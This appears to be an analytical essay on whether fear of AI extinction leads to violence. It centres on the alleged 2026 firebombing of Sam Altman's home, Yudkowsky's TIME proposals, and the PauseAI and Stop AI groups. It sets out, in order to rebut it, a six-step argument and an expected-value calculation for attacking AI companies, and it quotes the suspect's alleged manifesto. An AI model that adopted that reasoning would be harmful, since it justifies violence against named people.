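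Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then asked what worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

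This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that if the public worries more about one danger it must worry less about others. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Parliaments have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money, so the risk of extinction could still displace other subjects in both.

Silva and Oduro's figures give a partial test for research. Safety grew from 0.5% of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics didn't shrink to make room:

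2020: 318 / 6,946 ≈ 4.6%

2025: 1,213 / 20,160 ≈ 6.0%

At the mainstream conferences on machine learning and language, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, and safety papers had overtaken them. Ethics research might also have grown faster without competition from safety research for students and grants. Most of the safety research was not about extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming, control, biological risk or tests for dangerous abilities. Far more were about how models work internally or how to stop users from tricking them.

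The best support for the claim comes from companies' own rules. Leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but set no such threshold for racial discrimination. Companies may have left it out because existing laws already forbid it, but as a result, evidence of discrimination doesn't trigger the same response. Companies could include both kinds of danger. NVIDIA's framework, for example, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" as a risk and requires an independent ethics committee to review it.

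## Fear of AI extinction and the charge that it breeds violence, 2023–2026

Rationalists have warned for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone, and some critics think such warnings were bound to lead a believer to attack the people building it. In April 2026 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, and prosecutors accused him of trying to kill Sam Altman. Moreno-Gama had written about human extinction and named Yudkowsky as an influence. Altman is an obvious target for someone who takes the fear of AI to an extreme, unlike the people who died in the Zizian cases, who did not work on AI. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was psychotic at the time.

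### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), his essay for TIME, called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

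He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should fear war with it less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear powers, he wrote, should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

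*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* came up at a White House press briefing, and some readers wrongly accused Yudkowsky of demanding nuclear strikes or encouraging terrorism. In notes added to the LessWrong copy over the next two days, he explained that governments should destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. A commenter on the EA Forum copy understood this but was still alarmed, and thought it was time for effective altruists to take seriously the rejection of "naive utilitarianism", a way of thinking that leads people to do crazy-sounding things on the basis of a calculation.

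Yudkowsky's notes also dealt with violence by individuals, and distinguished lawful force, which backs every law and treaty, from unlawful force. He thought some planning laws were wrong, for example, but didn't endorse shooting a councillor who enforced them. He conceded that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force can be right, and that one could make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

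### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the fullest official account, *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document in three parts.

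In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He added that he "must lead by example" because he was urging others to kill, and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survived.

The defendant faces state charges that include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, according to Hayek's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack* (2026). The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. They carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years, respectively. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related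 To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he was trying to change public policy or coerce officials.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). On 5 May the defendant pleaded not guilty in state court, where the charges carry sentences of 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026).

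In June police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a young woman had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. On 8 July the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some mentally ill defendants to receive treatment instead of a trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing this for now. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

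### What he had read and watched

Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had explained his views to Andy Mills, a journalist who hosts a podcast about AI. Mills interviewed him in late January after Mills's team noticed him asking on a forum whether he could talk about violence. Moreno-Gama told one of Mills's colleagues that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione. In the interview, he said people shouldn't take the remark too literally.

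He first became curious about AI when he used ChatGPT at school. According to Longview Investigations, which produces the podcast, he said that the arguments of "people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy" had drawn him in, mostly through YouTube. Only Yudkowsky is plainly a Rationalist. Tegmark is a physicist whose Future of Life Institute works with people in the movement but did not originate in it. Leahy came to AI safety through an open-source AI project and has written on LessWrong, so he is better described as close to the movement than as a member of it.

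Nobody has reported that Moreno-Gama attended a LessWrong meetup or a CFAR workshop. He seems to have encountered the movement's conclusion about AI without joining the movement, as millions of other people have. This weakens the charge that Rationalist social life breeds violence, but not the charge that the message does, since Yudkowsky had used podcasts and a bestselling book to reach people outside the movement.

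Moreno-Gama also published six long posts on Substack between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one called "A Eulogy for Man", in which he praised a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas and asked readers to follow the warrior's spirit. Little of this comes from Yudkowsky, who had argued for a treaty. Besides writing about extinction, Moreno-Gama promoted "IQ nationalism" on his Substack, according to the podcast episode *The First Anti-AI Firebombing*.

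### PauseAI and Stop AI

The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI had both come across Moreno-Gama online. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder. Moreno-Gama told Mills that he joined PauseAI in 2024, after his mother suggested that he find an organisation. PauseAI replied that he had only joined its public server on the chat platform Discord and had no role in the group.

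He posted 34 messages there in about two years. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. After the attack, PauseAI banned him and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for".

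Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 after Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, expelled them for wanting to break the law in peaceful protests. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, describes how the new group fell apart in late 2025. Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. He then disappeared. That November, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. In early December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

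Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been non-violent. It also says that when Moreno-Gama asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, someone firmly said yes and he stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman that peaceful campaigns matter more after the attack because they give people "something other than violence to do". Her claim is plausible, though Kirchner had a peaceful campaign to work on and allegedly turned against its methods.

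Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, blamed their message, telling Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, answered that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups seeking regulation or a pause, which are distinct from those that want to destroy technology.

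### From extinction to violence, step by step

Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* accepts that the groups' condemnations come across as sincere, but argues that they don't close a "logical trap". The trap is an argument of this kind:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence, it will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. Companies will build one soon.
3. Lawful attempts to stop them will fail.
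4. Killing a few people is justified if it is the only way to save everyone.
5. Attacks on AI companies would prevent the superintelligence, or at least delay it.
6. So attacking them is justified.

Yudkowsky holds the first premise, which his critics usually attack. Lawfare points out that the danger depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Even a sympathetic *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would add "probably" before "dies".

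People can still use the argument to justify violence if they think extinction is only probable, not certain. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that if the risk was about 1%, nearly everyone would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged", but that at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists". The phrase comes from the *Dune* novels, in which humans wage war on thinking machines, and Moreno-Gama used a version of it as his username. The commenter was discussing treaties and airstrikes, but someone could apply the same reasoning to a firebomb. In January Moreno-Gama spoke of a "one in four chance" that everyone would die, far below the near-certainty in the first premise.

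The third premise was false in April 2026, because legislators were still meeting campaigners. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and talks with members of Congress when she heard about the attack. The fourth premise is much broader than the ordinary right to defend other people, which generally covers only an immediate threat, and nobody at Altman's house was about to kill anyone.

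### The Rationalists' reasons against violence

Rationalists have three main arguments against violence. The first is that it would fail. Several companies in at least two countries are building the most powerful AI, and each could replace a dead executive. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide ban because stopping one company, or even one country, would leave the others free to continue.

The second is that violence would discredit the cause. After the attack, Elmore had to spend her time in Washington answering questions about a man she had never worked with. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found broader evidence for this in campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or win territory. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. But the targets of those campaigns were very different from AI companies, and extremists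 don't always hurt their own side. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics by one group could increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement.

Both of these arguments depend on predictions. Let a be the chance that an attack prevents extinction and b the chance that it causes extinction, perhaps by turning the public against a ban that would have worked. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

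8,000,000,000 × (a − b)

If a is two in a million and b is one in a million, the attack saves 8,000 lives on average. If the two values are swapped, it results in 8,000 more deaths on average. No one can measure either chance, so the calculation can't justify an attack, but it can't rule one out for someone who is sure that a is larger.

The third argument is that people shouldn't trust this certainty. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* applies the argument to a standard puzzle in which killing one innocent person would certainly save five. He replied that he could never be in that position, because a human brain can't be certain that the murder is necessary and will work. If one in a thousand people who feel sure that a killing will save the world is right, the other 999 would murder someone for nothing while feeling just as sure.

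### A moral limit or another calculation

Moreno-Gama already accepted the first argument. When Mills asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person couldn't make much difference and killing Altman was "not practical". He also said that people needed to exhaust peaceful means before considering violence. Asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused and answered, "I'll say no comment." The exchange appears in The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). He was speaking to a reporter and may have been hiding his real opinion, but the only objections he stated were practical. If the charges are true, he acted despite them about ten weeks later.

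The argument from unreliable certainty is stronger because it requires people to refuse to kill even when their own calculation favours killing. It is still not an absolute moral limit, because it rests on a claim about human brains, and Yudkowsky accepted in the same essay that the rule might not bind a mind without human flaws. This makes little difference in practice, since every would-be attacker is human, but a believer could still decide that he is the rare exception, as Yudkowsky's concession about John Brown seems to allow. PauseAI left less room for this when it stated that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones".

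Yudkowsky's rule for individuals is also in tension with his proposals for governments. If a person's certainty about AI is too unreliable to justify one killing, it is fair to ask why it should justify risking a nuclear war. His best answer is that a treaty is public, that many governments would have to agree to it, and that any country could avoid an airstrike by complying. These checks catch some mistakes but not all of them, as the United States and its allies showed in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

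### Extreme opinions and violent acts

Research on extremism gives some support to both Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano. Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic research programme, cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Abrams argues that social media posts against technology may lead to violence, either directly or by letting other extremist groups exploit the grievance they express.

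An association doesn't show that the fear causes the support. People who distrust every institution might both fear technology and approve of violence. Surveys also tend to exaggerate approval. In 2022 the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues showed that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates of Americans' support for political violence.

The step from approval to action is larger still, which is why McCauley and Moskalenko treat opinion and action as separate pyramids. In earlier work they described two kinds of people who attack alone. One kind is isolated and aggrieved, and often has a mental disorder. The other feels other people's suffering intensely and believes he must stop it himself. Moreno-Gama's lawyer describes someone close to the first kind, but the writings that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama sound more like the second.

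People who attack alone often tell others first. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or in pairs, mostly without direction from a group. Nearly a third had a history of mental illness, and in about 64% of cases family or friends knew they intended to do something. Moreno-Gama had hinted at violence on two forums and to a journalist's team. The moderators were right to forbid such talk, but a ban doesn't change anyone's mind, and it stops moderators from seeing what the person is planning.

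### How rare the violence is

Nobody has counted the people who fear extinction from AI or all those who have turned violent over it, so the best anyone can do is to try low and high figures. The low figure for offenders is one, Moreno-Gama, if he is guilty. The high figure is ten. It includes Kirchner, everyone charged with murder in the Zizian cases and a few people the press may have missed. For believers, the low figure is 10,000, roughly the people closely involved in the Rationalist movement and the campaign groups. The high figure is 10 million, or about 4% of American adults. Over the four years since late 2022, the share of believers who turned violent would be:

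| | 10,000 believers | 10 million believers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 offender | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 offenders | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The United States has roughly 5 homicides per 100,000 people a year, which is about 1 killer per 5,000 people over four years if each homicide has one killer. Only the worst case in the table exceeds this rate, and it combines the broadest definition of an offender with the narrowest definition of a believer. The comparison is rough because the table excludes any ordinary crimes by believers and includes people accused of threats or attempts.

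Fear of AI is therefore almost useless for predicting who will be violent. Imagine a test that identifies nine out of ten future attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million believers, ten of them future attackers, it would flag 9 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people:

9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

More than 99.9% of the people it flagged would never hurt anyone.

But a low rate of violence doesn't show that the belief is harmless. A drug that kills one patient in a million still causes those deaths. To find out whether the fear causes violence, researchers would have to compare believers with people of similar age and mental health who don't share it, which would be very difficult with so few cases. The danger is also concentrated, so even ten attackers among 10 million believers would be a serious threat to the few dozen executives they might target.

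### Other explanations

Altman first linked the attack to a critical New Yorker profile of him published days earlier. Moreno-Gama had already been writing about extinction for months, so the profile can't explain his hostility, though it might have affected the timing.

Moreno-Gama doesn't seem to have been driven by fear of losing work to AI. When Mills asked whether he was mainly worried about the economy, a dictatorship or extinction, he chose extinction. Unlike Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, he was not against technology in general, at least in January. He told Mills that he opposed general intelligence rather than all AI, and wanted limits on the size of data centres. Fear of losing work to AI is common among people his age, though, and may help to explain why anonymous Reddit users cheered the attack. There is also a wider hostility to AI companies. The Next Web (2026) reported that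 unrelated people attacked Altman's home twice within 48 hours.

The AI companies' own warnings are harder to dismiss. Altman was warning about superhuman AI before he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Moreno-Gama gave the same figure, one in four, but didn't say where he got it. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* says Moreno-Gama's beliefs were close to those of many leading voices in the field. Anyone who blames Yudkowsky for spreading the fear should also blame the executives who repeated it while building the technology. But Moreno-Gama named Yudkowsky first, and Yudkowsky has been far more certain of disaster than either executive.

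Personal crisis is the explanation with the most direct support. Ward says her client is autistic and was suffering from acute psychosis, and his parents say his mental health problems had begun only recently. Mills found him "earnest, cogent" in January, but he could have had a breakdown after that. The apparent signs of planning don't rule out psychosis either, since people with psychosis can still sometimes make plans.

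Illness and belief can also both contribute to an attack. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, and those who do may attack what they already fear. If the defence is right, Moreno-Gama may have become violent because he was ill and gone to Altman's house because he feared extinction.
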